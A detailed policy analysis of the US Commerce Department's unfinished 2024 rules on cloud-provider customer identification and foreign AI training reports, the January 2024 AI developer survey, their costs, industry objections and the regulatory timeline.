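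A provider could have applied for an exemption from the identification program. To qualify, it would have had to set up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" to watch for warning signs of hacking, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, and respond by suspending accounts or calling the police. Its board or a senior manager would have had to approve the program. The Secretary would also have considered whether the provider cooperated with investigators and whether it had joined a consortium of companies that share data on abuse in ways that protect privacy. The Secretary could have revoked an exemption at any time. An exempt provider would still have had to report foreign AI training.

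Providers liked the idea of an exemption but had doubts about the terms. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, objected that BIS gave no timetable for decisions and no right of appeal. It suggested automatically exempting any provider that met recognized security standards, with no application required. Interest in a consortium continued after the comment period. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* describes a study with the Cyber Threat Alliance of how providers might set one up.

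### Cutting off a person or a country

The second part of the draft would have put into effect the special measures from the 2021 cloud order. Commerce could have investigated a foreign person or a whole country, either on its own initiative or after a tip from another agency or a provider. The Secretary would then have consulted the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. If the evidence was good enough, the Secretary could have banned providers from opening or keeping accounts, or attached conditions to them.

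Before acting against a country, BIS would have considered how much hacking came from there, whether hackers had obtained American cloud services there, and whether the country had an evidence-sharing treaty with the United States. Before acting against a person, it would have considered how much the person's services were also used for legitimate purposes and whether a milder step would be enough. BSA wanted the Secretary to try all diplomatic options first.

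BIS contradicted itself on when a ban would start. It wrote in the introduction that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the regulation no provider had to act until 180 days after the decision. Trump had instead asked for a single wait of 180 days after the identity rule became final. A decision would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary renewed it, so if providers could wait 180 days after each decision, a ban would oblige them to act for only the last 185 days of its first year, and the target would have had six months to move. Such a ban would have had little effect on a hacker who changes servers every few days. It could still have worked against a reseller with an established business or against a country, since neither can move so easily.

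### Reporting foreign training runs

The draft's AI section, 7.308, would require a US provider to report any "covered transaction", which is a deal made by or for a foreign person that leads, or might lead, to the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The provider would have 15 days to report, counted from the transaction or from having "knowledge" of it. BIS took the definition of knowledge from its export controls. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts, so a provider could not protect itself by declining to ask.

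In the simplest of the four examples BIS added to the regulation, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. BIS counted the agreement itself as the transaction, so if the companies sign on 1 March, the report is due on 16 March, even if training starts in the summer.

In the second example, an American company buys shares in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The American company has reason to believe that the foreign one will use the credits to train a large model, so it must report the investment. This applies even without a rental contract, because BIS had defined "transaction" as any transfer of value, explicitly including investments, acquisitions and mergers.

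Suppose an American provider invests $1 billion in an AI developer in Paris, $400 million in cash and $600 million in credits. The developer never gets a bill, but the provider can estimate what the credits will buy. If Nvidia H100 chips run at a third of their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 83 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $170 million, so the credits would pay for three such runs. The provider would struggle to claim it had no reason to expect a run of that size. If the credits were only $20 million, they would not cover such a run, and the provider might reasonably hold off on reporting until it learned more.

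In the third example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the planned model does not meet the criteria for reporting. After training begins, changes to the procedure or new findings about the model's abilities give the company reason to believe that the model will meet them. The transaction then becomes reportable, so a provider would have had to keep checking whether a model qualified after signing the agreement.

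In the last example, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a third company's building. The company doing the training must report, but the owner of the building does not have to.

If a customer bought through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had 15 days to report to the US provider, which would have had to pass the report to BIS within 30 days. The reseller's 15 days could start when it learned of the training, but the provider's 30 days always ran from the transaction. A reseller that learned 40 days after the transaction that its customer was training a large model could therefore report on time, even though the US provider was already ten days late.

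Each report would have had to identify the customer in about as much detail as an identification program required. It would also have had to give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of AI chip and the customer's precautions against theft of the model's weights. The provider would also have had to list any break-ins at the customer in the previous four years that had exposed its weights or source code. BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average. That might be enough time for the name and address, but a provider wouldn't ordinarily know about its customers' past break-ins and would have had to ask.

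### The missing definition

BIS never stated exactly which models a provider would have to report. The draft defines them as models that have "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or "technical parameters of concern", and that could help with some aspect of a cyberattack, from finding software flaws to spreading disinformation. A model would qualify if it met conditions that BIS would publish later in "interpretive rules". BIS wrote that these conditions might include an amount of computing, but gave no number.

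Biden's interim test, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, could have defined which models were reportable, but BIS left it out of the regulation. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and domain registrars, pointed out that almost any AI model could aid a cyberattack in some way, for example by generating phone numbers to dial. Without a numerical threshold, providers would have had to treat every foreign customer's AI project as reportable.

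The coalition also argued that BIS should not use an interpretive rule to set the technical conditions. An agency can issue an interpretive rule without public comment because it only explains an existing duty. If a rule adds duties, the Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to publish a draft and take comments. The coalition seems to have been right, because the technical conditions would have decided who had to report and BIS called them "binding". BIS could have avoided the problem by putting a number in the regulation and amending it later. It did put a number in the reporting proposal seven months later.

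BSA asked for a computing threshold of 10^26 operations. It accepted that such a threshold is imperfect, but thought it more objective than the draft's wording. It also wanted foreign customers to do the reporting, because providers often lack the information.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that providers cannot monitor what customers run and have no staff who could tell whether a program met the technical conditions. It wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own declaration. This is a fair point for most customers, but a run of 10^26 operations would keep 100,000 H100s busy for over a month, and a provider that reserves that many machines for one foreign customer will usually have discussed the purpose with it. The rule would have worked best with a threshold that limited it to the largest customers. The yearly certification, however, had to describe the tools a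 provider used to "detect" reportable training runs, which suggests that BIS expected providers to look for such runs and not just rely on customers' declarations.

### What would it have cost?

BIS estimated that the whole rule would cost companies between $276,633 and $171.7 million a year, with one-time costs spread over ten years at a discount rate of 7 percent. A 3 percent rate barely changes either figure.

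| Task | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing an identification program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying it each year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Teaching foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
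| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The highest total cost estimate is about 620 times the lowest, mainly because BIS did not know how many companies sell cloud services. For the low estimate, it counted a core group of 25 providers and assumed that a fifth of them already had a suitable program, leaving 20 that would need to set one up. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, bringing the count to 1,837. BIS acknowledged that most of these firms probably did not resell cloud services. The high estimate therefore has about 92 times as many companies setting up programs. It also assumes that each program costs nearly seven times as much, roughly $93,000 instead of $14,000.

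The cost per company rises because BIS assumed that a company would check 1,000 new accounts a year instead of 100 and revise its program three times a year instead of once. Checking accounts and updating the program make up 84 percent of the highest total cost.

Neither end of the range is convincing. BIS estimated that one check would take 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39. At that rate, a single provider with a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million, and even the high estimate allows for only 1,000 accounts per company. The calculation also covers only the work of managers and lawyers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reported one member's estimate that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. BIS had allowed $9,440 for this.

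The coalition also thought BIS had counted the wrong firms. The Census Bureau's category for companies that provide computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting has over 17,000 members. For the cost of each check, the coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 per customer review. Those figures overstate the cost, since a bank's review covers much more than a customer's identity, but checking a company with several owners would surely have cost more than $39.

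BIS also estimated that reading the companies' filings would cost the government $409,200, but the figures it listed (500 filings, two staff, ten hours each at $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000. It did not put a value on the benefits because it lacked the data. BIS expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule.

### What BIS took from the 2021 comments

In its advance notice of September 2021, Commerce asked how it should carry out that year's cloud order, and 21 commenters replied. According to BIS's summary, they generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, though some thought skilled attackers would get around any check. They also said that providers collected no standard set of customer data but normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

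BIS adopted several of the commenters' requests in its draft. It left out foreign subsidiaries, as they had asked. Some wanted freedom to match checks to risks, so BIS made the design of the identification program flexible. Others hoped to avoid compliance costs by following good security practice, and BIS added the exemption in response, although some commenters had opposed any exemptions. For the special measures, commenters had suggested building on the Treasury's sanctions procedures, and BIS consulted those when it wrote its own.

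BIS mostly just acknowledged the comments on other points. Some commenters had warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, and others had asked BIS to respect European privacy law. BIS replied that it had tried to keep costs down, and that the data it wanted either lacked legal protection or fell under exemptions, which it did not name.

### Would identity checks stop attackers?

BIS took comments on the 2024 draft in docket DOC-2021-0007 until 29 April and received 522, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). That was many more than in 2021, and the industry comments were far more hostile. In a joint letter with other trade associations, CCIA (2024) argued that identification programs would "do little" for the security aims of the two orders.

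Opponents had support from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of telecommunications and technology executives, which had examined the plan in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). In the passages that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes, the committee concluded that checks on foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. It also expected the trade in false identities to grow to meet the demand. It advised the government to develop best practices first and consider identity checks only afterwards.

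Attackers can get around a check by opening accounts with stolen cards and identities, hiding behind shell companies, or buying accounts that someone else has already verified. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen cloud logins, often for accounts that the owners no longer use. Checking customers when they sign up does nothing about accounts stolen later. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF doubted that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some American networks for at least five years.

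However, the first purpose in BIS's draft is to help investigators obtain records, a narrower aim than stopping every attacker. A provider that has kept a customer's details can still hand them over after a hacker has moved to another server. Even a customer who gives a false name leaves a payment record, a phone number and login addresses, any of which may turn up again in another account. These records are less useful when an attacker has taken over an honest customer's account or connects through a chain of other machines, which the committee thought most attackers did.

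The committee said it had not heard of any rigorous study of how these effects balance out. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition treated the lack of evidence as a reason to drop the rule, and the burden of proof does lie with the agency that wants to impose the cost. But the lack of evidence also weakens the committee's conclusion, which was a judgment by executives from industries that would have had to comply. A reasonable guess is that checks would have done little against state hackers and somewhat more against careless or less skilled criminals. There are many such criminals, and Cloudflare (2026) reports that even low-tier attackers now run sophisticated attacks through trusted cloud services.

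Attackers could also move to a foreign host that ignores the police. Later guidance from the NSA and agencies in several allied countries urges internet providers to block traffic from these "bulletproof" hosts and force criminals onto legitimate services. The agencies evidently prefer criminals to use services that cooperate with the police. By that reasoning, a check strict enough to drive attackers out of American clouds could backfire, while one that lets them in and keeps a record would be useful.

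The argument that customers could evade the checks is weaker for AI training than for hacking. A hacker needs one cheap server and can rent it with a stolen card. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks and has to negotiate for them with a provider's sales staff. ITIF warned that such a developer could stay just below the threshold. The developer could also split its work among several providers. Both tactics have drawbacks for the developer, and neither involves a false identity.

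BSA thought know-your-customer rules could play "an important role" if the government aimed them at the most capable models, and it asked BIS to split the draft into one rule for hacking and another for AI. The AI rule would have required checks on a small number of very large customers. By combining the two, BIS tied those checks to the dispute over checking everyone else.

### Which services, and whose customers?

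The regulation counts a service as IaaS only if the customer can run software on it "that is not predefined". In the introduction, BIS added that this definition covers content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic, and domain name resolution, which turns a website's name into the numerical address of a machine. BIS left out domain name registration.

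The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that customers mostly cannot run software on these services, so the introduction contradicts the regulation. It feared that providers, faced with large fines, would read the definition broadly and demand identity documents from anyone who wanted to start a blog or store family photos. That exaggerates what BIS wrote, but the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, had argued for a definition nearly that broad. It wanted to include web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processors, presumably because the same records would help studios find the people behind pirate sites. BSA wanted the rule to explicitly exclude services on which customers use the provider's own software or programming tools. BIS could have met most of these objections by deleting its list of examples.

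Opponents also doubted that the rule would affect only foreigners. Any foreigner can claim to be American, so a provider has to check the claim, and ITIF, BSA and the coalition all concluded that providers would end up verifying everyone. The coalition also argued that the emergency-powers act gives Commerce no power over a sale by one American to another. BIS could answer that it asked only for "reasonable due diligence" and that the rule stops applying once a provider is satisfied that a customer is American. But BIS did not say how much diligence is reasonable, so a small web host would probably have asked customers for more information than it needed to.

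### Privacy and customers who leave

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts what American companies may tell the government about their customers without legal process. Identity checks would mostly not conflict with the act, contrary to ITIF's view, because providers would keep the files themselves and send BIS only descriptions, totals and some details of unverified accounts. The reports on AI training are more likely to conflict with it, because they give the government a customer's name, payment details and login addresses without a warrant or subpoena. BSA objected to the AI section on these grounds, citing the Stored Communications Act, which is part of the 1986 law. BIS did not address the objection in its draft.

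In Europe, the objection is mainly political. The EU's highest court had already struck down the Privacy Shield, an agreement on sending Europeans' data to the United States, over fears of access by American agencies, and France had used similar fears to keep American companies out of its market for "trusted" cloud services. ITIF predicted that Europeans would use the new rule in the same way. BSA suggested keeping records for at most 90 days instead of two years, in line with advice from Commerce's standards agency to collect and keep as little personal data as possible. A shorter period would reduce what a thief could steal, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of keeping records, because investigators often discover an intrusion long after it began, as in ITIF's example of Volt Typhoon.

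Some groups worried more about users than about companies. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) describes the checks as a threat to free speech online. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition noted that people under repressive governments rely on proxies and similar services to stay anonymous. As foreigners, they would always have had to identify themselves, and a provider that could not verify them might have had to turn them away.

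Almost every industry group warned that foreign customers would go elsewhere, but none gave a figure. The warning is most plausible for small customers, who can move a website to a European host in an afternoon and have little reason to send their documents to an American one. BSA asked that customers be allowed to use an account while the provider checks them, which would have removed one reason to leave. Large customers have fewer alternatives. By BIS's own assessment, four large providers dominate the market, and few others can offer a foreign developer a cluster of the size the AI section was meant to cover.

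Some industry critics accepted customer checks in principle. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) supported the draft's aims and offered its criticism "in a spirit of partnership". *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reported that Microsoft asked BIS to drop "burdensome and ineffective" data collection and concentrate on the information with the greatest potential. CCIA (2024) went further and urged the department to reassess its whole approach, arguing that the rule's cost would hinder companies' existing work against abuse. Akin's lawyers still expected BIS to issue a final rule with new duties for providers and their foreign resellers, and were unsure only whether it would be narrower than the draft.

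## What did the January 2024 survey collect in place of a rule?

In the survey, BIS collected one round of answers from AI developers it had chosen, on roughly the subjects that its reporting proposal would later cover. It never published the questions or the results. As far as public records show, it sent nothing comparable to cloud companies about their foreign customers.

The fullest official account is a few sentences in the Federal Register notice of September 2024. BIS wrote that it had sent a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models", and had collected information that Biden's reporting instructions called for. Outsiders have to piece together the rest from officials' remarks, press reports and a trade group's complaints.

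### A new survey under an old clearance

BIS conducted the survey under the Defense Production Act, for which it has standing survey regulations. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports of AI*, those regulations contain no automatic reporting duties, so nobody has to report until BIS issues a survey. BIS therefore had to identify recipients before it could send the survey.

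The survey also needed a control number from the president's budget office. To get or renew one, an agency normally takes public comments for 60 days and then for another 30. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in 2025 to extend number 0694-0119, which covers its industry surveys in general. A new clearance for the AI survey would have taken all 90 days that Biden had allowed, unless the budget office had granted an emergency one. BIS has not explicitly said that it sent the January survey under 0694-0119, but it almost certainly did, since it planned to use the same number for the reporting rule.

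The clearance is an umbrella that lets BIS survey one industry after another without seeking a new clearance each time. In its 2025 request, BIS estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend an average of 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours in total. The 5,000 hours a year that it expected from the reporting rule would add less than 2 percent, and BIS saw no need to change the umbrella's estimates. But even if 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend about 30 times as long as the average respondent.

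The survey's subject was also unusual, because the budget office had approved surveys of an industry's capacity to produce things, and BIS was now asking about the dangers of the product. BIS describes its typical questions as covering employment, finances, supply chains and production, with "a few non-standard questions" for some industries. Nearly everything Biden wanted to know, such as whether a model could copy itself, would count as non-standard. This doesn't make the survey unlawful, because section 705 is much broader than the description of the budget office's clearance.

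In the September notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told readers that they could look up past surveys and their background papers under the control number. For a survey of the microelectronics industry, BIS filed a supporting statement that lists the topics, from mergers to research, and explains that the data will be used in a report to Congress. No such statement has been found for the AI survey.

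### Whom BIS asked, and about what

BIS has never named the companies. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who kept a public tracker of the 2023 AI order with two other Stanford centers, noted that Commerce had not disclosed who had to comply. They had found no further conclusive evidence by 31 May 2024.

The number of recipients is also unknown, as is the number that replied. In September, BIS referred to "companies that completed the survey", which implies more than one reply but gives no figure. Its estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds can't be used as a count of recipients, because that estimate depends on computing power, whereas BIS chose recipients by what it believed they were building or planning. No known model had passed 10^26 operations in January 2024, so if BIS had surveyed only companies with a finished model above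 the threshold, the survey might have had no recipients.

The best guide to the survey's questions is Biden's list of what developers had to report, including their training plans and red-team results. Bullock says the survey collected information similar to what the rule would have gathered regularly. The Software & Information Industry Association's complaints about the survey, in its comments on the reporting proposal, suggest that BIS also asked whether and when a company would pause development, which is not on Biden's list.

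Other accounts are less reliable. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), written on the day of the survey, lists ownership of the data fed to a model among what companies would have to report. Biden's order instead covers ownership of the model's weights. BIS could have asked about both, but Akin seems more likely to have repeated a mistake in early news coverage.

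The test results would have been hard to compare. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not written one. So if one developer reported that its model gave no useful help with a biological weapon and another reported a little, the difference might have come from the tests rather than the models. A developer that had run no such test could truthfully have reported no results.

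### What officials said

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the survey the day BIS sent it, at an event held by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. She said the government was conducting it under the Defense Production Act, and that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and give officials their safety results to review. *Wired* reported the remark, and *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* quotes it at length.

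Three days later, the White House marked 90 days since the order with a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). It said that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days, and that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" vital information, especially test results, and "must likewise report" large computing clusters. The fact sheet does not mention a survey, but Mayer Brown inferred in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) that the White House was referring to this survey.

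Both statements describe a continuing duty, as Biden had ordered, but a single questionnaire does not create one. A company that answered in February and decided on a new training run in June would have had nothing more to send until BIS asked again. BIS could have included a request for updates in the survey, and only the recipients would know. But its own notice suggests it did not. The September reporting proposal would have required companies that had completed the survey to report any additions or changes "since the survey", which would be odd if BIS had been receiving them all along. Bullock also calls it an "initial one-off survey".

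The White House considered the developer reports "implemented", but the Stanford researchers marked them "in progress" because full implementation would require continued collection and evaluation of the companies' information. They also marked the cluster reports "in progress", and noted that Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned clusters.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, promised even more. He told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies had to "meet that bar". But BIS had no safety standard to enforce, so a company that reported alarming test results had done everything the Defense Production Act required of it and could still release the model.

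By September, the Bureau of Industry and Security was calling the survey a "pilot survey" in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Neither Raimondo's remarks at Hoover nor the January fact sheet had presented it as a trial.

### What BIS learned

BIS has reported no findings from the survey. FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers* says the pilot survey "found" that the information would be vital for making models safe and secure. In its press release, however, BIS used "vital" to describe the information it expected to collect under the proposed rule, and attributed nothing to the survey.

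A year after Biden signed his order, the Commerce Department wrote that developers "have notified" it of their red-team test results and their plans to train powerful models. This statement is the closest thing to a result from the survey. It is good evidence that some companies answered and that they covered two of the main subjects of Biden's order. It does not show how many companies answered, how complete their answers were, or whether anything in them worried the government.

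The law requires some of this silence. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* on another survey under the same act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that it normally releases data only in aggregate and that answers are protected from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Trade groups later asked for the same assurance in the reporting rule. Aggregates work well when hundreds of manufacturers reply, but they can reveal too much when only a few companies do. If five AI developers reply and BIS announces that two of them have found a dangerous ability, each of the two can work out that one competitor has the same problem, and each of the other three can work out that two of its four competitors do.

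Confidentiality does not explain why officials said so little about the survey's existence. On 25 July 2024, Thea Rozman Kendler, the head of export administration at BIS, testified before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing with the Defense Production Act in its title. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Rozman Kendler, 2024) states that Commerce used the act to analyze the health of industrial sectors and mentions the misuse of AI as a coming challenge for export controls, but it never mentions that BIS had used the act to question AI developers six months before. Less than seven weeks after the hearing, BIS published the reporting proposal over her signature.

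A month before that testimony, Representative Obernolte had challenged Raimondo on the same use of the act. He spoke of the companies "you're proposing to apply this requirement to", as if the requirement were still to come. In the exchange that the Americans for Prosperity Foundation quotes, Raimondo defended the principle and did not tell him that the department had already required companies to answer a survey.

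### Was there more than one survey?

The September notice mentions only one survey. BIS also promised a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No public record shows that BIS sent it before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, or that BIS sent developers of general models a second survey.

This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because BIS doesn't have to announce a survey. The January one became public only because Raimondo mentioned it, and BIS didn't publish its date until September. For the period up to September, though, the notice is fairly strong evidence against a second general survey, since BIS used the January answers as the baseline for later reports. BIS wrote about the biological survey in the future tense. If BIS never carried it out, and the January survey didn't cover biological AI models either, BIS never collected the reports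 on them that Biden had wanted starting at the end of January 2024.

### Survey and rule side by side

| Feature | January 2024 survey | Reporting proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Companies that BIS had identified | Any covered US person with a large enough training run or cluster |
| How often | Once, as far as is known | Every quarter |
| Questions | Unpublished | Four published topics, with the detailed questions to follow privately |
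| Notice of future training | Plans a company had when it answered | Plans for the next six months, updated each quarter |
| Clusters | Required, according to the White House, but BIS describes sending the survey only to developers | Any owner of a cluster above the threshold |
| Biological models | No evidence of coverage | Left to a separate survey |
| Confidentiality | Section 705 | Section 705 |
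| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | The same |

The survey matched a rule in legal force and confidentiality, and BIS could send it without first publishing a draft and answering comments. It could supply most of what Biden wanted to know at the start of 2024 about the developers it reached. It also let BIS test its questions on real companies before designing a permanent system.

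The biggest loss from having no rule was regular updates. If quarterly reporting had begun when Biden wanted it to, four notices would have been due (on 15 April, 15 July and 15 October 2024 and 15 January 2025) before Trump revoked the order. BIS instead got one set of answers, which soon became outdated. For example, OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, so a reply from early that year could have mentioned it only as a plan.

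The survey was also a poor way to discover developers that BIS did not already know about. If an investment firm had quietly bought enough chips in March 2024 to train a very large model, it would not have had to report to BIS, which had not identified it in January. Under a rule with the proposal's dates, the firm would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, whether or not BIS knew it existed. Such newcomers were probably rare, because few organizations could afford a training run of that size. BIS could also have surveyed a newcomer later, but it would first have had to learn about the firm from someone else.

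Google and Meta own some of the largest AI computing clusters and also train models, so BIS could survey them as developers. A company that rents out AI chips but trains no models falls outside BIS's description of the survey's recipients. The fact sheet's claim that companies had to report their clusters may therefore have been true only of the developers who received the survey.

### No substitute for the cloud rule

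The surveys replaced only one of the two rules, the one for AI developers. At the Hoover event, Raimondo said that the government was "beginning the process" of requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large language models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*. The White House wrote in its fact sheet that developers "now must" report, but that cloud providers would have to do so only if Commerce finalized its draft.

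Neither arrangement therefore covered a foreign developer that rented thousands of American chips in 2024. Some big cloud companies train their own models and may well have received the survey, but nothing suggests that BIS asked them about their customers' models.

BIS could perhaps have surveyed cloud providers about their foreign customers. Section 705 lets the government question any person, and four large providers dominate the cloud market. Asking those four how many foreign customers had trained a model above 10^26 operations, and in which countries, would have covered most of the relevant machines. Privacy law might have kept customers' names out of the answers, but the providers could still have reported totals. BIS would have had to present the inquiry as a study of the defense industry, which is harder to do for foreign customers than for American developers.

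Even so, a questionnaire could have replaced only the part of the cloud proposal that deals with AI training. Most of the draft would have required providers to do something new, such as verify a customer's identity before opening an account or drop a reseller that ignored hacking. Section 705 does not let BIS make a company turn a customer away, so BIS could not require identity checks or impose the special measures until it finished the rule.

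## Why was neither rule finished by January 2025?

BIS started the reporting rule too late and put other work ahead of the cloud rule. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, the reporting proposal was 131 days old and the cloud proposal was 357 days old. No official who worked on either rule seems to have publicly explained the delay, so most of the reasons below are inferences from dates, planning documents and the rules BIS did finish.

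### The two calendars

The White House dates in the table come from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows security regulations through White House review.

| Rule | Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 19 January 2021 | Trump signs the 2021 cloud order | |
| Cloud | 5 August 2021 | Commerce sends its advance notice to the White House | 198 |
| Cloud | 13 September 2021 | The White House clears the notice | 39 |
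| Cloud | 24 September 2021 | Commerce publishes the notice | 11 |
| Cloud | 16 August 2023 | BIS sends the proposal to the White House | 691 |
| Cloud | 19 January 2024 | The White House clears the proposal | 156 |
| Cloud | 29 January 2024 | BIS publishes the proposal | 10 |
| Cloud | 29 April 2024 | Comments close | 91 |
| Cloud | 20 January 2025 | The administration changes | 266 |
| Reporting | 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the 2023 AI order | |
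| Reporting | 26 January 2024 | BIS sends the survey | 88 |
| Reporting | 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes the proposal | 229 |
| Reporting | 11 October 2024 | Comments close | 30 |
| Reporting | 20 January 2025 | The administration changes | 101 |

Commerce had 1,462 days to finish the cloud rule and 448 to finish the reporting rule. Almost half of the cloud rule's time, 691 days, passed between the advance notice and the day BIS sent a draft to the White House. The two White House reviews of the cloud rule took 195 days, about 13 percent of the total.

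### Slow compared with what?

BIS badly missed one of the deadlines in the two orders. Trump had given Commerce until 18 July 2021 to propose the identity rule, but by then the department had not even sent its preliminary questions to the White House. The proposal appeared 925 days late. BIS did much better under Biden's order, sending the survey on day 88 of 90 and publishing the cloud proposal on day 91. Day 90 was a Sunday, when the Federal Register is not published.

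Officials seem to have taken a deadline seriously when the president who had set it was still in office. Biden's White House announced 91 days after he signed his AI order that agencies had done everything due by then. It had less reason to track deadlines in an order Trump had signed on his last full day in office, although, as Chemical Facility Security News noted in 2021, that order was not among those Biden repudiated on taking office. After BIS published the cloud proposal and sent out the survey, it had no deadline for finishing either rule.

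Federal rules usually take years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. By January 2025, the cloud rule had been in progress for about four years and was still not final. The reporting rule would have been among the quickest if BIS had finished it by then.

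BIS has taken longer to write rules on a similar subject. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added some cybersecurity items to its control list. BIS proposed American rules for them on 20 May 2015, and the comments revealed "serious scope and implementation issues", according to an official summary in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIC Sends New Wassenaar NPRM to OMB* (2021). BIS issued a binding interim final rule on 21 October 2021, more than six years after the proposal. It then postponed the rule's start by 45 days, according to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security January 12, 2022* (2022). Commenters on the cloud proposal similarly complained that loose definitions would cover a lot of legitimate business.

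A rule on chemical plant security did worse. The Department of Homeland Security asked the public for ideas in August 2014 and sent a draft to the White House in April 2023. The White House approved its withdrawal in January 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025). The case is extreme because Congress had let the whole program lapse in July 2023, but it shows that an agency can spend ten years on a security rule without publishing a proposal.

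### The connected-vehicles rule

The comparison most unfavorable to BIS is with its own work on the connected-vehicles rule in the same months. That rule bars the import and sale of cars and certain parts if the hardware or software that links the car to outside networks or lets it drive itself comes from a supplier with close enough ties to China or Russia.

BIS first asked questions about connected cars in March 2024. It published the proposed rule on 26 September (Justia, *Bureau of Industry and Security September 26, 2024*, 2024) and took comments until 28 October. It released the final text on 14 January 2025 (Shenai, Hurewitz and colleagues, *BIS Issues the Final Connected Vehicles Rule*, 2025), and the Federal Register published it two days later, 112 days after the proposal and 80 days after comments closed. If BIS had also taken 80 days after comments closed on the other two rules,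 it would have finished the cloud rule in mid-July 2024 and the reporting rule on 30 December.

BIS's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which polices foreign technology in American networks, handled both the cloud rule and the car rule, so the two competed for staff. A different office, Strategic Industries and Economic Security, handled the reporting rule, so that rule did not compete with the car rule in the same way.

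The car rule was also easier in some respects. It rested on an order that Trump signed in May 2019, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025), and Commerce already had regulations for blocking deals under that order. A ban on certain suppliers is simpler to run than a scheme in which thousands of companies check their customers' identities. But BIS still had to understand a complicated industry, because carmakers buy parts through many layers of suppliers.

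BIS left the hardest part out of its final rule on connected vehicles, which exempts vehicles over 10,000 pounds even though the proposal had covered them. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025), BIS said it did this only because the supply chain for commercial vehicles was so complex, and that it would write a separate rule for them. It could have split the cloud proposal in the same way, finishing either the identity checks or the AI section and postponing the other.

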